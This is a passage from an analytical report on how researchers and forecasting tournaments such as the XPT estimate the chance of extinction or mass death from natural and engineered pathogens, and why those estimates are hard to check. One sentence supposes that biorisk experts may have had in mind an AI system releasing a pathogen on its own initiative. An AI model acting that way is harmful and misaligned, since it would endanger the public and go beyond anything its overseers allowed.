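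Extending the curve produces a probability of extinction. In an early conference summary, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity should now happen more than once in 12,000 years on average, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. Their later journal article gives figures only for epidemics like the 1918 influenza and COVID-19. With the values that Glennerster and colleagues use and without a cutoff, the curve gives about a 1 in 31,000 chance each year of an epidemic intense enough to kill everyone within a year. That is about 175 times the intensity of the 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic in the data. Glennerster and colleagues say that the formula must fail at some unknown point before extinction.

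The Pareto formula must fail near extinction, partly because the last survivors are the hardest to infect. An epidemic that kills 99% of humanity leaves 80 million people alive. With a = 0.71, the formula treats 7.92 billion and 8 billion deaths as almost the same size, so it gives that epidemic a 99.3% chance of killing everyone else too. But the 80 million would include people on remote islands, in isolated communities and at sea, and some people with natural resistance. They would also meet one another less often, which would slow the spread. The formula assumes that an epidemic is equally likely to double at any size, which is reasonable after a million deaths but not after half of humanity has died.

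Extinction is still possible. Survivors could starve or fail to repopulate after society collapsed, and attackers who wanted to kill everyone could release a pathogen many times or in many places. But these possibilities depend on how isolated some communities are, how food supplies fail and what attackers intend, and death tolls from past epidemics contain almost no information about these factors.

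Natural epidemics may also be a poor model for engineered ones. Natural pathogens evolved to spread, and killing all their hosts would bring them no advantage. An engineer could try to make a pathogen that evolution would not produce, so the historical curve might underestimate the danger. But the curve might instead overestimate it, because an engineer without evolution's millions of years of trial and error might fail.

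The historical record can't contain a human extinction, whether the risk has been tiny or substantial. Smaller disasters also provide little evidence about that risk. By Cirillo and Taleb's estimates, only the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death killed more than a tenth of the world's population. If the tail exponent they estimated applied all the way to extinction, about a quarter of epidemics that deadly would kill everyone. Humanity would still have had a 58% chance of surviving two of them, so its survival is little evidence against even that implausibly high figure.

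The historical curve is therefore useful for estimating the risk of epidemics that kill tens of millions of people, and perhaps hundreds of millions, but not the risk of extinction. The extrapolated figures are probably too high for natural epidemics, because isolated people are hard to reach. For engineered epidemics, they could be too high or too low. Researchers who want a probability of extinction have to ask people to judge it directly.

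### Two meanings of "tail risk"

A fat tail is a claim about how quickly larger events become rarer, which is narrower than "tail risk", a term often used for any event that is both rare and terrible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain attack has a one in a million chance each year of killing all 8 billion people and otherwise kills nobody. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year, which could justify a great deal of spending on prevention. But because there are no death tolls in between, data on smaller attacks couldn't be used to estimate the chance of the worst one.

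The claim that past epidemics have a fat tail is separate from the claim that a pathogen could cause extinction. Someone can accept the first and doubt the second, or worry about a pathogen designed to kill everyone without believing that the Black Death makes one more likely. A government that treats the two claims as one may think its four centuries of epidemic data cover extinction, although nearly everyone in the world survived those epidemics.

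## How likely do forecasters think extinction by pathogen is?

Published estimates of the chance that a pathogen will wipe out humanity range from about 1 in 30 per century to less than 1 in 600,000. Records of past epidemics contain almost no information about this risk, so every estimate comes either from asking people or from a calculation that includes at least one guess.

The oldest of the main estimates comes from a survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by an engineered pandemic before 2100 was 2% (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*). Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, reached much lower numbers by extrapolating from past attacks, past wars and a risk assessment of laboratory research. In his 2020 book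 *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30. "Existential catastrophe" includes a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The most elaborate exercise is the XPT, for which FRI collected separate estimates from biorisk experts and superforecasters.

The last column of the table converts each estimate to a century, assuming that the risk is the same every year.

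| Source | Method | Original figure | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | One author's judgement | 3.3% in 100 years | 1 in 30 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Informal conference survey | 2% before 2100 | 1 in 46 |
| XPT biorisk experts | Survey after a tournament | 1% by 2100 | 1 in 77 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, terrorism | Extrapolation from past attacks | 0.00014% a year | 1 in 7,100 |
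| XPT superforecasters | Survey after a tournament | 0.01% by 2100 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, warfare | Extrapolation from past wars | 0.00005% a year | 1 in 20,000 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, research | Laboratory risk assessment and a guess | 0.0000016% to 0.00008% a year | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |

The highest figure is about 20,000 times the lowest, but this exaggerates the disagreement, because each of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three figures covers only one route to extinction. The upper ends of those three figures add up to about 1 in 3,700. Among the estimates that cover every route, Ord's is about 250 times the superforecasters'.

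The three highest estimates look close but are not independent. Ord, Sandberg and Bostrom all worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and FRI recruited some of its experts from organisations that work on existential risk. Other estimates fall between the extremes. Williams lists a 2021 forecast from the website Metaculus of a 0.17% chance that a pathogen would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100.

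The differences between these estimates affect whether spending to prevent extinction is worthwhile. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that $250 billion would buy a century of better health systems worldwide and cut the risk of extinction by 1%. They calculate that this would compare well with ordinary healthcare, even for a government that largely ignores distant generations, if the yearly risk of extinction is above 1 in 10,000, or about 1% a century. The three highest estimates in the table exceed that risk, and the others are far below it. If all future generations count equally, a dollar spent on preventing extinction saves at least 100 times as many years of life as a dollar spent on preventing smaller attacks, even at the lowest estimate.

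### Two calculations and the guesses inside them

Millett and Snyder-Beattie base their estimate of the risk from research on a 2015 report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance that an accident in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens causes a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research is done in the United States, to get a yearly chance of 0.016% to 0.8%. FRI's later median of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic falls within this range, though it covers a different event.

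The last step is to assume that one such pandemic in 10,000 leads to extinction or an equivalent disaster. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call this number "somewhat arbitrary" and deliberately conservative. If they had chosen 1 in 100, the range would run from 1 in 6,250 to 1 in 125 a century, and its upper end would be close to the experts' estimate in the XPT. No data on pandemics can show which number is better.

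For terrorism, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use earlier studies of chemical and biological attacks, which found that attacks with ten times as many deaths are about a third as common. If that pattern held for attacks of any size, about 1 attack in 71,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that the survivors of such an attack also die out, which gives a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 710,000.

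This formula only works for attacks that kill at least one person, and most biological attacks have killed nobody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the 2001 anthrax letters caused deaths. Counting only deadly attacks would make the estimate about 40 times lower. The formula also implies that one attack in ten kills more than 100 people. If that were true of all 42 incidents, the chance that none of them killed more than 100 people would be only about 1%.

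Millett and Snyder-Beattie nonetheless regard their estimates as conservative, because past attacks can't reflect future technology that lets many more people obtain advanced weapons. They also argue that uncertainty about a very low estimate usually raises the risk. For example, using invented numbers, if someone is 95% sure of the terrorism estimate but sees a 5% chance that the true risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, their overall estimate should be about four and a half times the original. Most of that overall estimate comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. The argument is sound, but the result depends on the 5% and the 1 in 10,000, which are also guesses.

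### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts). Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. Each team summarized the best case for its median forecast and for plausible higher and lower ones. Finally, participants read another team's summary and could revise their answers. FRI paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurate predictions of other participants' forecasts.

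Fourteen of the questions concerned biology, but FRI asked the most extreme ones, about catastrophe and extinction from natural and engineered pathogens, in a separate survey at the start and end of the tournament. It worried that a written argument about how a pathogen could kill everyone might help somebody do it (an information hazard), so participants gave numbers without reasons. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that participants did not discuss the tournament's best-known extinction estimates during the tournament, even though it was built around discussion.

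The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows come from the final stage of the tournament and the others from the survey at the end.

| | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity in five years | 3.63% | 8.14% |
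| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity in five years | 4% | 10.25% |
| Natural pathogen causes a catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

### From a tenth of humanity to everyone

The experts' median probability of extinction by an engineered pathogen is 100 times the superforecasters', but their median for a catastrophe is less than four times as high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens after a pathogen has killed a tenth of humanity. Dividing the medians suggests that superforecasters expect roughly 1 in 80 engineered catastrophes to end in extinction, while experts expect 1 in 3. Respondents to the 2008 conference survey gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people and a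 2% chance of extinction, a ratio of 1 in 5, which is closer to the experts' view.

The experts' medians also imply that a catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity has about a 1 in 3 chance of going on to kill 10%, and that one that kills 10% has about the same chance of going on to kill nearly everyone. Such similar odds are hard to believe for a pathogen that escapes by accident, because the last survivors would be the most isolated people on Earth. The pattern makes sense only if many of the catastrophes the experts had in mind come from attackers who set out to kill everyone.

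Only 7 of the 14 biorisk experts completed the final survey, so the expert median of 1% is the middle of seven answers. A 95% confidence interval for that median would have to run from the lowest answer to the highest. Eight of the original 14 experts were graduate students, and one was a professor. FRI believes these experts worry more about extinction than attendees of an ordinary global health security conference would.

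The forecasts about biological weapons don't fit the extinction forecasts well. The median expert expected no attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050. The superforecasters, who were less worried about extinction, expected about 0.19 such attacks, mostly by states. That averages about 0.7% a year, more than twice the 0.3% that FRI's later panels gave for attacks and accidents together. Williams suggests that one or both groups failed to connect their overall estimates with particular routes to disaster. The experts may also have been thinking of routes that the weapons questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own initiative, or have expected most of the danger to come after 2050.

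### The arguments for low and high figures

The final survey didn't ask for reasons, so nobody can trace the 1% or the 0.01% to an argument. The closest evidence is what the teams wrote about smaller disasters.

For natural pathogens, most teams started from history, which they thought implied a yearly chance of about 0.3% that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity. If that rate continued, the chance by 2100 would be 20–24%. The superforecasters' 3.63% implies a yearly rate about a sixth as high. Participants mostly attributed such reductions to vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health. One team added that many of the worst epidemics struck people who had never met a disease that was common elsewhere, and that in a connected world only a pathogen new to everyone could do the same. Teams also gave reasons for higher risk, noting that travel spreads diseases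 faster and that ageing populations are more vulnerable.

For engineered pathogens, the teams disagreed about which past events to count. Most counted only successful attacks of the size in question, which usually gave a starting rate of zero. Others wanted to include attempts and suspected cases. The teams also disagreed about how hard it would be to make a virus that was both lethal and contagious enough, and about whether anyone would use it.

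Participants disagreed about motive in much the same way as they had about lone attackers, but those with higher forecasts also argued that technology was making pathogens easier to create than to defend against. A few groups have wanted to kill on this scale. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, and a group called R.I.S.E. wanted to kill most of humanity to protect nature, but neither had the means.

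Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that disease has driven a species of rat on Christmas Island and several amphibian species to extinction. They also cite the Western Abenaki, a Native American people who lost 98% of their population after contact with Europeans brought several new diseases at once. Disease can therefore kill nearly everyone in a population without immunity, but 2% of the Abenaki survived, and 2% of humanity today would be about 160 million people.

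### Why did four months of discussion change so little?

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing beliefs because nobody would find out for decades who was right.

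Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold while the experts' rose slightly, so the gap between the groups grew from roughly tenfold to a hundredfold. Williams reports the same changes among people who answered both surveys, so dropouts don't explain them. Without written reasons, nobody can say why the superforecasters lowered their estimates. They may have learned something from discussing smaller epidemics, or become more used to giving very small numbers.

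Some participants blamed the format in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates whose notes seemed hastily written. Another wished for live calls to explore disagreements in more depth.

A later FRI study of AI risk suggests that better conversations would not have resolved the disagreement. FRI brought together 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical about extinction from AI, and many of them spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, FRI's research director, says the participants came to understand one another's arguments but hardly converged. The groups started about 25 percentage points apart, and learning the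 answer to the best short-term question FRI could find would have closed that gap by only about one point. Karger thinks the disagreement comes from different expectations about the distant future and broader views of the world, such as how well governments respond to danger.

The XPT results fit this explanation, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear war. A person's estimate for pathogens may reflect how fragile they think civilisation is more than what they know about biology. But a general tendency to give high or low estimates can't explain why people rank the risks differently. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought an engineered pandemic was about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

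### Does predicting other people's answers show who is right?

FRI found that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. It calls this skill intersubjective accuracy, and reciprocal scoring rewards it.

This result could be evidence for the lower estimates if people who understand others' views are also better at weighing evidence. But the same pattern could appear even if neither group were more skilled. Suppose 80 people put a risk at 0.01%, 20 put it at 1%, and everyone assumes the others agree with them. The 80 will predict the overall median correctly, while the 20 will be wrong by a factor of 100. If the 80 had said 1% and the 20 had said 0.01%, the people giving the higher estimate would have had better intersubjective accuracy.

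Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI risk overestimated how worried others were. Those participants have a reason to check their reasoning, since they misjudged how unusual their views were, but this doesn't show that the risk is low. Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't settle how high the risk is either, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

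### Can anyone give a meaningful answer of 0.01%?

Estimates of very small probabilities can depend heavily on the format of the question. When FRI asked members of the public for the chance of extinction as odds, such as 1 in 10,000, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. One reader of the announcement suggested that people associate percentages with ordinary events such as elections, and odds with unlikely events such as winning the lottery. Another thought the examples given with each version of the question might matter more, in which case people were anchoring on the examples and the format itself made little difference.

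An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts had thought about the risks before. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one among the public would be a factor of 1,000, which is larger than the gap between the XPT's two groups. Karger says in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

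In 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed the methods researchers use to quantify existential hazards and found no single best one. They complained that people who study existential risk often cite figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist. The 2008 conference survey is an example. Sandberg and Bostrom called it informal, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie use it as one of their three models while warning that its answers are probably unreliable.

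Seth Baum replied that better estimates will take more work because the easiest methods tend to give the worst results. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of an existential catastrophe. A government needs to know whether it is 1% or 0.01% if only the extinction risk could justify the cost of better disease surveillance, but not if it would improve surveillance anyway to deal with ordinary epidemics.

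In 2018, David Manheim questioned the low estimates for natural pandemics, arguing that the probability of very large ones is more uncertain than earlier analyses or the historical record suggest. His argument challenges a common view among specialists. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Future Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers Biorisks*, attribute "the vast majority" of global catastrophic biological risk to human agency. The XPT superforecasters, however, thought a natural catastrophe slightly more likely than an engineered one. Both groups thought extinction was more likely to come from an engineered pathogen.

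The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) is one of two reviews of the tournament report that the organisation published that year. The Unjournal later used the language model Claude 4.5 to compare the report with the journal version. The comparison suggested that FRI had acted on some of the reviewers' comments but not on a request for more statistical measures and inference, though The Unjournal cautioned that this finding could be wrong. More statistical detail would especially help readers of the biological results, because a table of medians doesn't show whether a figure is based on seven answers or 73.

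### Estimates that predate today's AI

No comparable panel appears to have estimated the risk of extinction by pathogen since AI models began to outperform virologists on written tests. In its later surveys, FRI asked about 100,000 deaths, and the highest level of harm in Saeri and colleagues' study starts at a million deaths. The XPT participants gave their final answers in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

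The fivefold increase from FRI's first biological survey can't simply be applied to the XPT figures for 2100, because those forecasts already include whatever the forecasters expected AI to do by then. In an invented example, a forecaster thought in 2022 that AI would create a constant yearly risk of extinction from 2045 onwards, and now thinks that risk began in 2025. The period of risk grows from 55 years to 75, so the total risk rises by a little over a third.

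The increase would be much larger for a forecaster who had not expected AI to help attackers at all, and could be close to zero for one who thinks AI will improve vaccines and disease surveillance as quickly as it helps attackers. The survey that produced the extinction figures did not ask XPT participants to explain their answers, so it is unknown which of these views they held.

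## Why are these probabilities elicited and not measured, and can they be checked?

Every published probability of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe depends at some point on asking people what they think. To measure such a probability, researchers would need many comparable events to count, a way to observe the outcome without relying on anyone's opinion, and a known margin of error. An insurer estimating the chance of a car accident has all three. For an attack by one person or a small group, researchers have all three only for the first steps towards a catastrophe.

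| Step | Comparable events | Observation independent of opinion | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers virology questions | 322 questions on the VCT | Yes, a fixed answer key | Yes, about 5 points either way for a score near 50% |
| Novices succeed in a laboratory | 153 people in Active Site's trial | Yes, blind checks of samples | Yes, but large |
| Someone decides to attack | About two similar cases in 30 years | No, because some plots stay secret | No |
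| The attacker gets past police and other obstacles | Few biological cases, so analysts borrow from other crimes | Partly | No |
| The attack starts an epidemic | None | No | No |
| People die | Natural epidemics only | Partly, because old death tolls are rough | Only for natural epidemics |

Active Site's trial replaced one guess with a measurement, but the overall probability is still a guess because that measurement has to be multiplied by another guess. Even if we knew the chance of laboratory success exactly, Righetti's estimate for trained biologists would still be uncertain by a factor of about 220. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a similar problem for existential risks in general, where data can inform the estimates but are mostly unreliable in the range that matters.

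Engineers can sometimes estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by breaking it down into smaller failures they can observe, giving each a probability and combining them. Jackson and colleagues trace this method to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which applied it to nuclear accidents. It works when people can list the ways a system might fail and collect data on each, but nobody has comparable data on how often people decide to start an epidemic.

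Two FRI panels each gave a median of 0.3%, which suggests that the survey procedure produces stable answers. Their agreement doesn't measure the risk or show that the answers are right, because both panels drew on the same scarce evidence and may share the same habits of thought.

### What quiet years can show

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. A year without an epidemic had a 99.7% chance according to the first and a 98.5% chance according to the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.012. Over n quiet years, the factors multiply:

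odds after n quiet years = odds before × (0.997 / 0.985)ⁿ

Ten years without an epidemic would favour the lower forecast by a factor of 1.13, so someone who started out thinking the two forecasts equally likely would then give the lower one a probability of 53%. Reaching odds of ten to one in its favour would take about 190 years without an epidemic. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by a factor of five, and it would take another 133 years without one to cancel that out.

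These figures assume that the risk stays the same for two centuries, which few people would expect while AI is changing so quickly. FRI's forecasts are only for 2028, so they can be compared with only one observation.

Even the number of past events is disputed, because scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, there has been at least one human-caused epidemic far above the threshold in the past 80 years, a rate of at least 1.25% a year. If it didn't, the count may be zero.

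Scoring the forecasts doesn't separate them any better. Under the Brier score, which squares the error, the first forecaster's penalty for a quiet year is 0.000009 and the second's is 0.000225, a difference of 0.000216. In an election, a forecaster who gives the winner 70% beats one who gives the winner 60% by 0.07, about the same gap as 324 quiet years would produce. Ordinary events therefore decide almost the whole ranking in a tournament that mixes them with rare ones.

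Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom always reports it while the other never answers less than 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of leading on the Brier score.

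Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of a trillion questions is so large because they give the two forecasters different questions, so luck on the ordinary ones hides the difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, they would tie on every event with a probability above 1%, and about 80,000 questions would be enough. If every question were about an event with a probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. A research group could therefore test whether people exaggerate risks of around 1% by asking about several hundred unlikely events of many kinds whose outcomes would be known within a year. For risks below 1 in 10,000, the test would need about 80,000 such questions, which makes it impractical for the lower extinction forecasts. It would also measure only how well people judge unlikely events in general, and someone who judges those well might still be wrong about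 epidemics.

### Two old forecasts of attacks

In late 2004 and early 2005, Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a survey to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), he wrote that their answers suggested a risk "as high as 50%" of an attack with nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapons somewhere in the world within five years, and as much as 70% within ten.

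Lugar didn't ask survey respondents for either figure. He asked about each type of weapon separately. For a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" within five years, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 19.7%. The medians for nuclear, chemical and radiological attacks were 10%, 15% and 25%. Lugar warned against simply compounding these risks because they are not independent, but he didn't explain how he had combined them.

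Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, report that no combination of the averages or medians produces Lugar's figures. But treating the four risks as independent and compounding the medians gives 48% for five years and 67% for ten. Lugar may have done roughly this, despite warning against it, and then rounded up.

Others repeated his combined figure without these details. CBS News reported the 50% as the experts' conclusion, and Righetti repeats it as their estimate. An appendix to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study (2024) quotes a later work that wrongly presented the separate ten-year figures for the whole world as risks to the United States. According to that work, the high end of the experts' range for a nuclear attack would justify five times as much defensive spending as the low end.

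Booker and colleagues state that none of the attacks had happened by the time they wrote. That is reasonable, but it depends on how one reads "major" and "numerous", which Lugar never defined. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq killed dozens of people with chlorine truck bombs, mostly through the explosions. In 2013, the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus, but Lugar's question about chemical weapons covered only terrorists.

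If the mean five-year forecasts had been right throughout the twenty years and independent of one another, the chance of seeing none of the four kinds of attack in that time would have been about 2%. The experts therefore probably overestimated the overall danger, although the evidence is weaker if the four risks tend to rise and fall together. The chance of twenty years without a biological attack would have been 42%, so that period has barely tested the biological forecast, even though it was dozens of times higher than most estimates today would be for a five-year period.

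Booker and colleagues call the experts' predictions poor, but some of their tests are too strict. They count answers of 0% as correct because nothing happened, but an event that didn't happen may still have had a 10% chance. Their criticism of the survey's design is stronger. The type of weapon and the length of the period explained only 8% of the variation in the answers. Lugar didn't ask the experts for their reasoning, so nobody can tell what explained the other 92%.

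In December 2008, a commission created by the US Congress made a similar forecast that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, this prediction drew more attention than the commission's 15 recommendations. The Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* criticizes the commissioners for writing more than 100 pages without justifying the forecast, beyond mentioning that they had talked to many experts.

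This forecast is also difficult to score. In April 2013, a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, and nobody died. The forecast sets no minimum number of deaths, so someone who counts ricin as a weapon of mass destruction could call the forecast correct, though most people would call it wrong.

### Does skill on short questions carry over?

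The XPT is better evidence of accuracy because its organisers wrote questions they could score. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

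Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI performance, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in making clean hydrogen cheaper and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't sceptical about all technology.

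FRI's first biological panel also underestimated how quickly AI's virology skills would improve. Forecasters who still make this kind of error may therefore be underestimating the overall risk of an epidemic.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. FRI explains that many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. A good score on such questions can mislead. Someone who gave every large epidemic a probability of zero would have the best Brier score in every year without one and the worst possible score when one happened. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual forecast, by about one standard deviation, which supports asking a panel over trusting one expert.

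FRI also checked whether participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was related to their views of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results don't show whose extinction estimates to believe. But the participants were so similar in accuracy that any relationship would have been hard to detect, so the results don't prove that forecasting skill is useless for distant risks.

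*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) was co-written by two of the tournament's organisers in the year it took place. It describes forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One asks how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will have been declared, and both groups of forecasters expected about two. The result will test their judgement of ordinary epidemics, which are closer to the subject than mathematics competitions but still very different from an engineered pathogen.

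### How the question changes the answer

When FRI asked the public about the risk of extinction, answers given as odds were about a million times lower than answers given as percentages. Psychologists have reported smaller effects of question format for decades. In 1983, Baruch Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor asked people how deadly influenza is. People who estimated the number of deaths per 100,000 cases typically answered 393. Others were told how many people had caught influenza and estimated how many of them had died. Their answers worked out to 6 per 100,000, about 65 times lower.

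People usually give an event a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. The students gave "unnatural" causes a probability of 32%. When others judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately, their answers added up to 53%. Lugar asked about four types of weapon separately, which may have raised his combined figure in the same way. A biosecurity panel might also give a higher total if it estimated accidents, lone attackers and state programmes one at a time.

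Estimates can also shift toward a number people have already seen, called an anchor, even when that number is accurate. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues told some people that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents, and told others that about 1,000 died from electrocution. Both groups then estimated deaths from other causes, and the group that heard the larger number gave higher estimates for most of them. Experts may likewise stay close to 0.3% if they read in a briefing that an earlier panel gave that figure.

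Narayanan and Kapoor point out that reciprocal scoring makes this worse, because the XPT's published medians now give everyone the same starting point. Estimates could then converge over the years without new evidence, and readers might mistake that convergence for growing knowledge.

People also favour round numbers. In the Lugar survey, 12.3% of the answers about attacks fell between 50% and 59%, compared with 4.5% in the band below and 3.7% in the band above. Booker and colleagues infer that many experts answered exactly 50%, which people often use to mean they have no idea. Lugar's charts also put every answer above zero but below 10% into one band, which hides most of the disagreement that matters for rare events. An expert who said 0.01% looks the same as one who said 9%.

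The experiments on causes of death tested ordinary people, but even a much weaker effect among specialists could produce the fivefold difference between 0.3% and 1.5%. Survey organisers could find out whether it does, at almost no cost, by asking a random half of a panel for percentages and the other half for odds.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past events, reasoning from a reliable theory, or appealing to their own judgement. Extinction from AI has no similar past events and no such theory, and nobody can test the forecasters' judgement. Governments owe an explanation to people who lose out under a policy, such as developers who would lose access to open AI models, and citing a panel's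 estimate of, say, 3% does not provide one.

Their essay is about AI causing extinction, but its argument also applies to biological estimates, to some more strongly than others. Estimates of extinction by pathogen have all the same weaknesses. Researchers have more evidence for estimating the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, with data from natural epidemics, some past plots and now a laboratory trial. A sceptic can dispute Righetti's figure for willingness to attack, for example, and see how the total changes. Righetti's estimate therefore explains more than a bare percentage would, though it still includes a number nobody can measure.

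JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, raised a related objection to models of catastrophic terrorism in *Rare Events* (2009). The report argues that nobody can validate a model that predicts events that have not occurred, and that "unvalidated models cannot be relied upon". It recommends working on smaller, well-defined pieces of the problem that researchers can test, and it rejects the idea that urgency justifies relaxing scientific standards. Active Site's trial follows this advice well. But a government that has to decide on a safeguard this year can't wait until researchers have tested every piece.

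*Validating terrorism risk assessment models* addresses how analysts can give the most useful advice when no attacks have been observed, and proposes a special definition of validation for models used in that situation. Reviewers can check whether a model's reasoning is sound and its inputs are traceable. Passing those checks would make the model more useful for comparing policies, but it wouldn't show whether an estimate of 0.3% or 1.5% is closer to the truth.

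The main defence of using probabilities is that a government's decisions imply a probability even if it refuses to state one. Suppose, with invented costs, that a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. At $8.75 million per death, the American figure that Righetti uses, the safeguard is worth its cost if the chance without it is above about 0.23%. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower.

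In this example, the safeguard is worth its cost at either 0.3% or 1.5%, so a rough estimate is enough. If it cost $5 billion a year, the break-even point would be about 1.1%, and the decision would depend on which forecast was right. No survey can settle that at present. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This is good advice for measures such as disease surveillance, which also protect against natural outbreaks, but it is less helpful for safeguards that only prevent attacks, since those are worth paying for only above some level of risk.

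Molly Hickman, who worked at FRI before joining the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She points out that they too make claims about the future when they call a risk "negligible" or predict that restricting AI would increase the danger, and she asks how large that increase would be. She thinks the warning signs a forecasting exercise identifies and the changes in people's estimates as evidence arrives are its most valuable parts, and matter more than the exact distribution of answers.

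One of Hickman's examples shows both the risk and the benefit of using numbers. She imagines someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times the stated total. She also calls the increase tenfold, when it is a thousandfold. But readers can find these mistakes only because she wrote the numbers down. They couldn't have found them if the person had called the risk "remote" and said they would become "much more concerned" after an attack.

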